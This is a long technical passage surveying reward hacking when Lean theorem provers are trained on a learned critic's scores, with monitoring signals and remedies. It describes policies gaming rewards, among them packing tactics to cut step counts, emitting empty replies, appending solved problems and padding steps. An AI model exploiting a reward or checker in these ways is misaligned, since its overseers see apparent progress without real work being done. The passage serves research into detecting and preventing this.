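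Both kinds of change appear in the proofs that the sum of the first n cubes equals the square of the sum of the first n numbers. The RL4 proof uses more than 50 tactics, most of them repeated simplification. At one point it discards its hypotheses with `clear *` and starts a second induction. The RL5 proof uses about a dozen tactics to do one induction, rewrite the sum with a known formula and split into even and odd cases. Most of the improvement is real, because only the last line of the RL5 proof packs tactics together, using `<;>` to run the solver `grind` on both cases.

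The team also recorded every completed call to Lean during the search on all 244 theorems. The mean times below are the total time divided by the number of calls.

| Measure | Before RL | After RL4 | After RL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to Lean | 24.57 million | 18.01 million | 5.99 million |
| Total time in Lean | 699 hours | 1,067 hours | 805 hours |
| Mean time per call | 0.10 s | 0.21 s | 0.48 s |
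| Calls that Lean accepted | 58.1% | 61.3% | 35.0% |

From RL4 to RL5, the number of calls fell by 66.7%, but the time in Lean fell by only 24.6% because each call did more work. Hard theorems took most of this time. After RL5, the median theorem needed 257 calls and the mean was about 24,500, so a small number of long searches account for most of the totals.

Lean accepted a smaller share of actions after RL5 than after RL4 because the actions were longer. Among actions of 64 to 127 characters, Lean accepted 33.0% after RL4 and 34.2% after RL5, and the accepted ones ran equally fast. But after RL5 the prover wrote far more actions of 64 characters or longer, and each extra line is another chance for an error.

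### Did the policy exploit the step count?

The main support for this reading comes from Wang and colleagues' limitations section. They write that in the later stages the model "increasingly exploits" Lean features for combining several proof operations in one action, which can make a proof appear to take less computation without reducing the actual amount. The nearly constant number of tactics per proof between RL4 and RL5 and the rise in time per call also fit this account.

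The policy learned to prove more theorems rather than just to lower the step count. The prover solved 39 more theorems after RL4 than before reinforcement learning, and after RL5 it solved all of those and four others. The search trees also shrank by a factor of about 20. Most of that shrinkage was not due to packing, because almost all of it came before RL4, when there was little packing.

The timing also fits the theory poorly, because the penalty of one unit per action applied from the first stage, but median action length rose only from 19 to 23 characters over RL1 to RL4. The prover may have run out of real shortcuts. After RL4, 49% of the proofs on the 151 theorems already took a single action, so packing may have become the easiest way to shorten the rest. Alternatively, one of the changes in RL5 may have caused the packing. The measurements can't distinguish these explanations, because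 the budget, the number of attempts and the size of the updates all changed at once.

Most of the lengthening happened before the selection of low-cost proofs began at B13, so the selection can't explain most of it, even though it directly favours packed proofs.

| Batches in RL5 | Median length of the actions tried | Accepted by Lean |
|---|---|---|
| B00 | 29 characters | 50.3% |
| B09 | 79 | 26.9% |
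| B10 to B12 | 84 to 85 | 25.6% to 25.9% |
| B13 | 94 | 31.4% |
| After B13 | 93 to 95 | 31% to 32% |

The actions grew by about 65 characters, about 55 of them before B13. After that, their length hardly changed and Lean accepted more of them. Each batch used different theorems, so some of these changes may come from the problems rather than the model. Selection might also have kept the actions from getting shorter.

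The critic's contribution is the least certain. When Wang and colleagues set every predicted value to 0 during search, the number of solved theorems fell from 195 to 193. On the 193 theorems that both versions solved, proofs averaged 16.5 actions with the critic and 17.4 without it. (These averages cover all successful attempts, so they are higher than the 5.2 in the earlier table.) The critic therefore slightly shortened proofs and perhaps had no effect on how many theorems were solved.

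This is weak evidence about training, however. The team removed the critic from the finished prover only at search time, after its scores had influenced five stages of training data. The rest of the search stayed the same and apparently still penalized each action on a path by one unit, so it still took the number of steps into account. The search budget was also large. The full prover solved 188 theorems with 512 simulations per attempt and 195 with 8,192, which leaves little room for better guidance to help. By comparison, replacing the model that retrieves library theorems with one of Lean's rule-based tools reduced the number of theorems solved by 10 or 30, depending on the tool.

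Packing could also arise without a critic. As Wang and colleagues point out, a search with a limited budget finds a proof more easily if the proof is only two actions deep. Packed proofs would then appear more often among the successes, the policy would imitate them, and the next round would contain more of them. This pressure would come from the search budget, so a better critic would not remove it.

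*BFS-Prover* offers a rough comparison, since it has no critic and no step-count target. Its mean proof length rose from 10.2 tactics in an earlier round to 16.7 in a later one, while the share of very short tactics (up to 10 tokens) fell by only about 2.3%. Its search ranks states by the total log-probability of the tactics so far, which stays roughly the same when two tactics are joined into one, so the ranking doesn't favor packing. But the team removed the easiest theorems in every round, which by itself raises the mean length, and the two provers differ in many other ways.

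AlphaProof's reward subtracts one for each tactic, and some of its published proofs are very dense. The supplement by Hubert and colleagues includes a two-tactic proof of an inequality from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. The first tactic contains five `linarith` calls that supply its arguments, and the second gives `nlinarith` five hints. The search limits needless length only when several sampled tactics lead to the same state, in which case it keeps the one that scores lowest on a combined measure of text length and running time. Hubert and colleagues do not report whether tactics grew longer during training, so the density of this proof could reflect the reward, the search budget or the problem itself.

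The evidence from Reap therefore indicates that the policy adapted to a target that counted actions, and that this adaptation accounts for most of the drop in actions between RL4 and RL5. It does not show that the critic's scores caused the adaptation or that the prover became worse at proving theorems.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A team could start from the RL4 model and repeat RL5 several times on the same batches of theorems, changing one thing in each run.

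| Change to RL5 | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Train the critic to count the tactic names left, not the actions | Whether the critic's unit causes packing |
| Set both the critic's predictions and the charge per action to 0 during training searches | Whether any step count in the search causes it |
| From B13, keep two successful proofs at random instead of the two with the lowest cost | Whether the selection of data sustains it |
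| Keep RL4's budget, single attempts and full passes through the training set | Whether the new training schedule causes it |

An unchanged RL5 run would be the baseline. After training, each model would attempt the same theorems with the same budget, and the team would compare tactic names per action, tactic names per proof, time in Lean and the number of theorems solved. If packing stopped only in the first run, the critic's labels would be the likely cause. If it stopped in the second run but not the first, the charge per action in the search would be a better explanation. If it continued in all four, the remaining explanations would be that a limited search tends to find shallow proofs first, or that several causes combine and no single change removes them all.

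The second run needs both changes. If only the predictions were set to 0, the search would still prefer paths with fewer actions, as it apparently did in the published test. The first run needs a separate check that the critic has learned its labels, because predicting tactic names may be harder than predicting actions. A critic that failed to learn its labels would also stop pushing the policy towards packing, which could be mistaken for success.

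The experiment is feasible for a model of this size. Wang and colleagues report that all five stages took 60 GPU-days in total on Nvidia A100 chips, so five versions with three runs each would take at most 900 GPU-days, and less if every run started from RL4. The repeated runs matter because the published RL4 and RL5 models differ by only four solved theorems, a gap that could easily arise by chance with one run of each.

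## Recognising that the prover is exploiting the critic

Wang and colleagues found the longer actions in Reap by comparing models after training. A team that uses a critic's scores as rewards needs to notice trouble while training is still running, because each update can move the policy further towards states the critic overrates. These are the signs to watch for, from the most reliable to the least:

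- The critic's scores rise while the share of theorems proved, as checked by the kernel, stalls or falls.
- The critic predicts more finished proofs than the current policy achieves from the states it reaches.
- States with high scores remain unproved when a larger search tries them again.
- The number of steps, the number of goals or the mix of tactics drifts.

Nobody appears to have published this kind of monitoring for a formal prover trained on a learned critic's scores. The known patterns come from informal mathematics, where several teams have trained language models on scores from process reward models, which rate the steps of solutions written in ordinary language.

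### Scores that rise while quality falls

The classic measurements concern scores for whole answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models that learn which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its scores counted as the true, or gold, reward. Smaller models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from its preferences and supplied the proxy reward used to train the policy. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

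The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and let d = √KL. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. The score is back at its starting level when log d = α/β, which is about 2.7 times as far out. Larger reward models and more preference data both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

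*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

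where K is the KL the policy may spend, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.1, 10,000 comparisons support a KL of about 7.6 and a million support about 12.2. So a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling on the gain by only 27%. The model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, but the predicted growth with data fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model very well.

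The fall in quality can be small enough to miss. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on scores from written marking criteria. On medical questions unlike its training data, its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

Critics for Lean score proof states and usually learn from proof attempts, so there is no reason to expect the same constants. I expect a similar rise and fall, but nobody seems to have measured the curve for a formal prover.

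### What happened when step scores were the reward

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) put process reward models through three increasingly demanding tests. In the first, they edited existing solutions. Rephrasing a solution changed the average score by 0.02 or less for both of the 7-billion-parameter models they tested, one from the Qwen family and one from Skywork. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered the average score by 0.78 for the Qwen model but only 0.15 for the Skywork model.

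They then ran an optimizer that looked for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions. With 100 tokens, it raised a smaller Skywork model's average score on eight solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. The larger Skywork model never averaged more than 0.35, and the Qwen model's scores went down.

In the third test, a small language model trained on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with the process reward model's score as its only reward. With the smaller Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The language model had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This sentence earned full reward because the Qwen model detects the first wrong step, and the sentence contains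 no mistake.

Tiwari and colleagues also rephrased the solutions of the policy trained on Skywork's scores, without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. They attribute this drop, 43% of the gain, to style. The rest of the gain may not reflect better reasoning either, since accuracy hardly changed. The problems were also very hard for such a small model, so it had few real successes to learn from. A Lean prover would have the same problem on theorems it never proves. A Lean team could run a similar test by renaming variables in the states its policy reaches and rescoring them.

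*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) had more success with a method called PURE. Its process reward model had the best score reported at the time on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution. When each solution step was credited with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, the run collapsed at training step 25. PURE instead bases the credit on the lowest reward in the solution. This raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3% at the best saved checkpoint, about the same as the 48.3% from rewarding correct final answers.

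At step 270, the verified reward dropped sharply while the process reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues could see this because they logged the verified reward without training on it. The policy had started writing irrelevant replies such as "Thank you.", or nothing. The process reward model reads a solution from left to right and cannot detect that nothing will follow, so it gave these replies high scores. This happened in every run that used process rewards alone.

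In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), the reward model writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. The policy learned to attempt the given problem and then append a different problem that it could already solve. The reward model judged the appended problem, so the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Training with a simpler reward model that gave only a verdict seemed fine until step 400, then suddenly collapsed. But a policy doesn't always end up exploiting a learned reward. After the team required exactly one answer with nothing after it, training on the verdicts gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, against 43.9% for training on checked answers.

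These results also show why a good offline score is not enough. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a reward model's accuracy at judging fixed solutions may not predict how useful it is in training.

### Plotting the critic's score against checked proofs

In a Lean run, the kernel supplies the gold score. The team can regularly run the current policy on a fixed set of theorems with a fixed budget and count the proofs that the kernel accepts, excluding any that depend on `sorryAx`. It should also plot separately the theorems that the policy has never proved, because all the positive reward on them comes from the critic.

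The other curve should show the critic's average score after a fixed number of tactics, such as three. Total reward can be the wrong thing to plot. With potential-based shaping, all the critic's scores except the starting one cancel out of the total, so the total cannot rise while success stalls.

If the critic predicts the policy's chance of finishing the proof, its average score over the states reached after three tactics should equal the policy's success rate from the start, counting a finished proof as 1 and a failed attempt as 0. For example, if the policy proves a theorem in 30% of its attempts, the scores should average 0.3 after the third tactic. If they average 0.6, the critic overrates those states by 0.3 on average.

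A critic that predicts remaining steps has no such check. If the policy used to get 3 tactics into a 12-tactic proof and now gets 8 tactics in, the critic's score should improve even if the policy still never finishes. Rising scores with flat success are therefore a reason to investigate the critic, while rising scores with falling success are a reason to stop the run. Flat success is also hard to interpret in small samples, since no successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

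*Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns models for legal reasoning, proposes two ways to summarize the curves, one of which is the correlation between proxy and true rewards over a moving window of training. The paper gives about 1 as the healthy value, but a Lean critic that predicts the chance of a proof can't reach that, because a state with a true chance of 0.5 sometimes leads to a proof and sometimes doesn't. A fall from the run's starting level is more informative. The correlation is undefined on theorems that the policy never proves, because the true reward is always 0.

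The other summary is the regret gap:

(rise in proxy reward) − α × (rise in true reward)

Here α is how much the proxy reward rose for each point of true reward gained during the first tenth of training. If the proxy rose by 0.10 in that period while success rose by 0.05, α is about 2. If the proxy has since risen by 0.40 in total and success by 0.06, the gap is 0.40 − 2 × 0.06 = 0.28. This assumes that early training was healthy, which was not true of the Qwen run in *Reward Under Attack*.

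### Predicted and actual completion rates

To find which states the critic overrates, the team needs to compare scores with outcomes in each range of scores, since averages don't show this. The right label for a state, as Sonoda and colleagues define it, is whether continuing from it for the remaining budget produces a verified proof. A prover that works in single attempts already generates these labels during training, since each attempt continues from the states it visits. The team only has to save the critic's score for one state per attempt and record whether the attempt ends in a verified proof. In a prover that uses tree search, most states get too little of the budget for this, so the team would need to run separate attempts from them.

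The team should choose the depth of the saved state before the attempt starts. Picking a random state afterwards would bias the result, because an early state is more likely to be picked from a short attempt than a long one, and short attempts succeed more often.

The numbers in the table are invented. The team ran 400 proof attempts before training on the critic's scores and 400 more after 200 updates, with the critic frozen. It saved the proof state after the third tactic of each attempt, and no attempt ended before that.

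| Critic's score | Average score in this range | States before training | Proofs before training | States after 200 updates | Proofs after 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.10 | 160 | 16 (10%) | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.40 | 120 | 48 (40%) | 80 | 28 (35%) |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.60 | 80 | 44 (55%) | 100 | 45 (45%) |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.90 | 40 | 34 (85%) | 160 | 72 (45%) |
| All | | 400 | 142 (36%) | 400 | 151 (38%) |

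Adding up the scores gives the number of proofs the critic predicts. Before training, it predicted 148 and the policy found 142. After 200 updates, it predicted 242 and the policy found 151. Of the 91 missing proofs, 72 are in the top row. The policy now reaches four times as many states with scores above 0.75, but finishes 45% of them, down from 85%. The margin of error on the 45% is about 8 points if the attempts are independent, and larger if many concern the same theorem, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

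*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends subtracting the gap that existed before training, to separate the proxy's original error from the error that training added. Here the original gap was 6 proofs and training added 85. It also warns that the gap depends on the proxy's units, so gaps can't be compared across critics with different scales.

The states used to test the critic must come from the current policy. If the team had kept testing it on the 400 states from before training, its predictions would still have looked accurate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that, in monitoring generally, a proxy can remain valid on old reference cases while nobody knows whether it describes the behaviour that training now favours.

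The table works directly for critics that output a chance of success, like those in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* and *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*. A critic that predicts costs needs a different comparison. Jain and colleagues checked the cost estimates in LEVER's search by taking the logarithm of predicted cost over actual cost, which treats guessing double and guessing half as equal errors. They tested on 64 goals from problems that were not used for the worked examples in the estimator's prompt. For a critic that predicts remaining steps, this comparison covers only states from which the policy finishes the proof. The team should also report the share of unfinished states, because the worst overrating would be there.

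### Searching again from high-scored states

In the invented example, 88 of the 160 top-scored states led to failed attempts after training. The policy may be too weak to finish the proofs from these states, or the states may be unprovable. To find out which, the team could run a much larger search from each state and try to refute it.

Suppose the search proves 20 of the 88 states, the team refutes 50, and 18 remain undecided. Then between 50 and 68 of the 160 top-scored states are unprovable, or 31% to 43%. Before training, 6 of the 40 top-scored states led to failures, so at most 15% were unprovable. The policy has learned to reach unprovable states that the critic scores highly.

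If the larger search had instead proved 80 of the 88, the critic would still be overrating the states for single attempts, perhaps because its labels came from long searches. But the policy would mostly be reaching states from which a proof exists, so it would need to get better at finishing proofs rather than at avoiding dead ends.

A failed search is weaker evidence than a refutation. The search should use an earlier version of the policy or a different prover, because a policy that stopped proposing `induction` during training may fail on the same states even with a larger budget. The highest scores tend to be too high even with an unbiased critic, so the team should also compare the results with those from before training.

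### Drift in steps, goals and tactics

A change in the prover's style is very easy to measure, but it can have many causes other than exploiting the critic. The most useful examples come from *ScalePRM*, where different reward formulas produced opposite changes in style.

One reward formula gave 40% weight to the share of steps marked correct and 60% to the final verdict. The policy responded by splitting simple operations into many small steps. On one problem, its solution grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 steps by training step 270. If 4 of the original 19 steps were wrong and all the added steps were correct, the share of correct steps would rise from 79% to 90%, adding 0.04 to the reward without fixing any of the errors.

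Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so the policy put its whole solution into one step, which earned 1/1. Cheng and colleagues also saw the number of steps shrink in *Stop Summation*, but for a different reason. They compared each response with the average reward per step of the others, which took more credit away from responses with more steps, and the policy ended up writing one very long step.

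Drift can also become visible only a few steps before training collapses. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards and gave rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. Up to step 360, none of the correct solutions were highly repetitive or hit the length limit. Both kinds appeared at step 361, and training collapsed at step 365. The answer checker had accepted long, repetitive solutions because their final answers were right. Giving these solutions no reward did not help much, because the policy learned kinds of repetition that the team's measure couldn't detect. A measure of drift is therefore more useful for monitoring if it isn't part of the reward.

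The closest case in formal proving uses feedback from Lean instead of a learned critic. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) describes a prover trained on pairs of better and worse tactics. The paper suggests that longer tactics happened to be valid more often in these pairs, and that this biased the prover towards longer tactics that were not necessarily useful. In the best models, valid tactics became shorter.

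Long proofs alone are weak evidence of exploitation, since *LeanPolish* (2026) notes that provers trained only on success or failure write long proofs too. A fall in the number of steps also means little without a measure of the work in each step, as Reap's packed actions showed. The best control is a second run from the same starting model, rewarded only for finished proofs. Drift that appears only in the run with the critic is much stronger evidence of exploitation.

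For a Lean prover, the team could track:

- tactic names per action and Lean's running time per proof
- goals opened per attempt, as well as goals open at the end
- hypotheses that the rest of the attempt never uses
- in finished proofs, the share of tactics that the team can delete without breaking the proof

The total number of goals opened matters because a prover can repeatedly open and close easy goals without this showing in the final count. The goal-count formula in *Leanabell-Prover-V2* would reward this behaviour if a team used it to compute rewards for unfinished attempts.

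### Which patterns can carry over to Lean

Lean rules out some of these exploits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes policies that guess the right answer and invent reasoning to go with it. A checker that sees only the answer cannot detect this, whereas Lean's kernel checks the reasoning itself. But the prover can still collect the critic's rewards on a proof it never finishes, and Lean accepts many tactics that make no progress.

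| Pattern in informal mathematics | What Lean prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Appending a solved problem | Counting it as a proof of the original theorem | Proving easy, unrelated lemmas if the critic's score rises with each one |
| Fluent but false reasoning | Using a false claim without proof | Stating a false claim as a new goal that the critic rates as easy |
| Empty or irrelevant replies | Text that is not a valid tactic | Using `skip`, which does nothing, to stay in a state with a high score |
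| Splitting work into many steps | Nothing | Adding useless facts such as `k : n = n` |
| Putting everything into one step | Nothing, if the combined tactic is valid | Packing many operations into one action |
| Long repetition in correct solutions | Nothing, if the proof is valid | Padding finished proofs with redundant tactics |

Whether these moves earn a reward depends on the reward rule. For example, `skip` earns one if the reward is the raw score but not if it is the change in score.

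The padding in the last row can occur even without a critic. In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), Lean's warnings about unnecessary steps don't affect the reward as long as the whole proof passes. Padding is less harmful than the other patterns because the theorem is still proved, but it makes proofs longer and uses up the budget.

A falling rate of Lean errors is not evidence that the critic is working, because a tactic can ruin a proof without causing an error. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* describes an idealized value that grows while a proof has no errors and collapses permanently at the first one. This fits provers that write a whole proof and cannot repair it. But the chance of success also collapses when `clear h` deletes a hypothesis the proof needs, and Lean reports no error there. A policy trained on a critic that misses this could make fewer errors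 and score higher without proving more theorems.

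## Making the critic and its reward harder to exploit

When the policy starts to reach states the critic overrates, a team can correct the critic, limit the reward the policy gets from the critic's errors, or change what the score measures. Nobody appears to have tested these remedies on a formal prover trained on a learned critic's scores. The evidence comes from provers that use critics to guide search, and from language models trained on learned rewards for other tasks, mostly informal mathematics.

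| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Where teams have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel states the current policy reaches | The critic has no data on new states | Extra search | Formal provers, for search |
| Train on hopeless goals | The training data contain no false goals | Refutations, and mistakes about hard goals | Formal provers, for search |
| Use several critics and score pessimistically | Errors that differ between critics | Memory, and low scores for unfamiliar states | Language models, as a reward |
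| Freeze the critic between rounds | Scores that shift during training | More time to exploit each error | Formal provers, for search |
| Cap the reward | Rewards that grow with the number of steps | Less feedback | Informal mathematics, as a reward |
| Fade the reward out | Bias late in training | Less help on unproved theorems | A proposal from general reinforcement learning |
| Normalize the state display | Scores that depend on names and order | Lost hints | Formal provers, as varied training data |
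| Charge for time, text or expanded tactics | Packed actions | A new quantity to exploit | A proposal for formal provers |

### Relabelling the states the policy reaches

Reward training moves the policy away from the states in the critic's training data, so the critic needs labels for the new ones. One round could go like this:

1. Run the policy and save some of the states it reaches, with the critic's scores.
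2. Make several fresh attempts from each saved state.
3. If a high-scored state rarely leads to a proof, run a much longer search from it and try to refute the goal.
4. Refit the critic on the new labels and on any old ones that still hold.

If the critic predicts V, the label should be the success rate in step 2, and the longer search should only be used to separate hard states from hopeless ones. The attempts in step 2 must also be new, because a state with a true 0.9 chance of success still fails about one attempt in ten, and labelling it from those failures alone would wrongly teach the critic that the state is bad.

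The longer searches take most of the extra compute. If a batch contains 400 attempts and the team runs 40 long searches that each use as much compute as ten attempts, the searches double the round's compute. The policy can learn from any proofs the searches find, which offsets part of the extra compute.

HunyuanProver refits its success model every round on new search trees. It also turns the last state of some unfinished attempts into new theorems for the prover, so the prover searches from those states again. The aim was to give the policy more varied training data. *Compile to Compress* trained its first critic on randomly guided searches, then used each critic to guide the searches that trained the next one.

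*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a Lean prover that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If the prover fails on a hard problem, the team retrains it on the search traces from the failed attempts and tries again. The retrained prover solved some problems that the original could not solve with the same search budget. But one network supplies both the tactics and the scores, so the gain may have come from better tactics alone. None of these projects compared a relabelled critic with an old one while keeping the policy fixed.

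### Adding hopeless goals as negatives

A critic trained without any false goals needs examples of them. According to *LeanPolish*, several provers, including BFS-Prover, already get negative examples from tactics that Lean rejects. These examples don't cover `clear h`, which Lean accepts even when removing the hypothesis `h` makes the goal unprovable.

*Aristotle* comes closest to the remedy. Its critic, which guides search, learns from proven states and from nearby states that the search disproved or could not prove "after significant effort". The search can disprove goals because, from any state with a single goal, it can also move to that goal's negation. The paper doesn't report how the critic performs without the negative examples.

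The critic's negative examples should come from the same theorem as the provable states they accompany. *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough* (2026) trained models to recognize the Lean state that a tactic leads to, and used them to rank states in search. One training method did better when the wrong answers came from other theorems, and another did better in every run when they came from the same theorem. The paper explains that keeping the theorem fixed removes a shortcut. A critic could take a similar shortcut by only recognizing easy theorems.

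### Relabelling the state after `clear h`

Suppose the policy now proves the running theorem in 80% of its attempts, and the critic correctly scores the starting state 0.8. Applying `clear h` leaves the state `n : ℕ ⊢ n ^ 2 > n`, which the critic also scores 0.8. A longer search finds no proof, and the goal is false at n = 0, so the team changes that state's label to 0.

The effect on similar states depends on the critic's input. Suppose the new batch contains 30 visits to the starting state, 24 of which led to proofs, and 10 visits to the state after `clear h`. The table shows the scores after refitting for three simplified critics. All four states scored 0.8 before refitting, and 0.8 is correct for the two true ones.

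| What the critic reads | `h : n ≥ 2 ⊢ n ^ 2 > n` (true) | `⊢ n ^ 2 > n` (false) | `h : n ≥ 1 ⊢ n ^ 2 > n` (false) | `⊢ n ^ 2 ≥ n` (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Only whether there is a hypothesis | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The exact text, without the arithmetic | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A perfect critic | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The critic that reads only the goal can't distinguish the first two states, so it gives both the same averaged score. If the reward is the change in score, `clear h` still earns 0, as it did before the relabelling. Adding more copies of the false state doesn't help, because the two scores stay equal. With 40 copies instead of 10, both would be 0.34, which is far too low for the running theorem.

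The other two imperfect critics now penalize `clear h` by 0.8, but the policy can weaken the hypothesis instead. They don't penalize the tactic `replace h : n ≥ 1 := by omega`, which leads to the third state, and that state is false at n = 1. The next round of relabelling would find this state. The team can save a round by adding close neighbours of each refuted state in advance, both true and false, with a Lean proof or refutation for each.

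### When the relabelling budget is too small

The inequality 19x² − 60x + 90 ≥ 0 is true for every real x, because 19 times the left side equals (19x − 30)² + 810. A Lean user reported that plain `nlinarith` failed to prove it, and the search probably needs to suggest the square (19x − 30)² as a hint. If it never does, it finds no proof, and it can't find a counterexample because none exists. The team could still label the state 0, even though the inequality is provable.

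The refitted critic may then lower its scores for similar inequalities, including 20x² − 60x + 90 ≥ 0, which `nlinarith` can prove. A policy trained on these scores would visit such states less often, so it would have fewer chances to discover the hint, and the next round would collect fewer labels that could correct the mistake. Underrated states therefore tend to be corrected less often than overrated ones, which the policy visits more. Search can have the same problem if it drops low-scored states, as the search by Acharya and colleagues does.

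A larger search budget helps, but slowly. The earlier policy, which picks a workable tactic a quarter of the time, proves an eight-tactic theorem once in 65,536 attempts on average. A relabelling search of 1,000 attempts would miss the proof 98.5% of the time, and one of 100,000 would still miss it 22% of the time.

Only refuted states should get a permanent label of 0. An undecided state can keep its measured success rate, but that label should expire when the policy changes. Each round should also search again from a few old undecided states with a larger budget. This limits the damage from false negatives, although it can't find them all.

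### Using several critics

A team can train several critics on different data or from different random starts and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), on training language models from human preferences, describes three ways to do this. Averaging is the simplest, but one critic with a large error can still raise the average enough for the policy to exploit. Taking the lowest score is safe as long as at least one critic doesn't overrate the state. The third option subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, so disagreement between critics lowers the score.

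The scores below are invented, and the last column subtracts twice the variance.

| State | Three critics' scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a useful lemma | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| After `clear h` | 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| After `exfalso` | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.7 | 0.76 |

The average score ranks `clear h` above the lemma, and both pessimistic scores correct this. Neither helps with `exfalso`, because all three critics make the same mistake. This shared mistake is likely if they all learned from finished proofs, where `False` is usually a provable goal. The training data therefore still needs to include unprovable goals, even when several critics are used.

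*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) tested this on a summarization task, using scores as rewards. Training on the average of several reward models still led to significant overoptimization, but adding a penalty for disagreement among them eliminated it. The penalty lowered the policy's score from the reward models and raised its score from the stronger model that served as the true reward. The paper suggests that the penalty may also stop the policy from exploring unfamiliar outputs, whether good or bad. This could be a serious problem for a prover, because proving a hard theorem may require passing through states that none of the critics has seen.

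Running several critics also takes memory and compute, a problem that *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) addresses with a lighter estimate of uncertainty. The extra time may be small for provers that write long texts. In *Compile to Compress*, scoring took less than 0.1% of the running time, because the critic reads each attempt once while the prover writes it token by token. Scoring would take a larger share for a prover that writes one short tactic at a time.

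With potential-based shaping, the team should take the lowest critic score for each state and then compute the change between states. The lowest score depends only on the state, so the changes still cancel. If the team instead computes each critic's change and uses the lowest one as the reward, the changes no longer cancel and the policy loses reward at every step where the critics disagree, which would make longer proofs look worse for no mathematical reason.

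### How often to update the critic

Freezing the critic keeps the rewards consistent, but it also lets the policy learn to exploit the same errors. Suppose the policy uses `exfalso` in 1% of its attempts at a theorem, and each update multiplies the odds by 1.5 because the critic overrates the result. The share is 7% after 5 updates, 37% after 10 and 97% after 20. In a batch of 400 attempts, the team would have 28 examples to relabel after 5 updates, enough to find the problem before most attempts use `exfalso`. Refitting the critic after every update would leave few examples for each new critic and make the rewards noisier.

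A slowly changing critic is a compromise, but its old errors last longer. If each round's score is 90% of the previous round's score and 10% of the new critic's, a hopeless state that starts at 0.8 is still at 0.47 after five rounds, even if every new critic scores it 0. A refutation should therefore take effect at once. The team should also keep refuted states in the training data after the policy stops reaching them. Otherwise the critic may forget them, and the policy may return to them.

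A team can also limit how quickly the policy changes. The PPO training algorithm stops pushing up an action's probability once it has risen by a set proportion within an update. *ODIN* (2024), which studied language models trained on human preferences, found that this limit helps reduce reward hacking. The limit slows the policy between updates of the critic, but the policy can still reach the same exploit over many policy updates.

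Formal provers that use critics to guide search follow different training schedules. *NanoProof* alternates between collecting a fixed amount of proof data and making a fixed number of updates, while Reap took much larger steps in five stages. Neither team tested its schedule against another. The gap between predicted and actual proofs, described in the previous section, would be a better trigger for updates than a fixed timetable because it shows when the critic's scores no longer fit the policy.

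### Capping the reward

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on informal mathematics, adding a process reward model's scores to a reward for correct answers. Rewarding correct answers alone gave better results. With the added scores, the model learned to add useless steps, some only a single word or an emoji, and one such solution received a total reward of 146. With a length penalty, the reward still favoured some artificial test solutions that repeated a step or added nonsense at the end.

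The team then tried two caps, called Clip and Delta. Clip replaces each step's score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a chosen threshold, so no step earns more than 0. Delta uses the difference between adjacent steps' scores, which limits the total in much the same way as potential-based shaping. Both stabilized training on several models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

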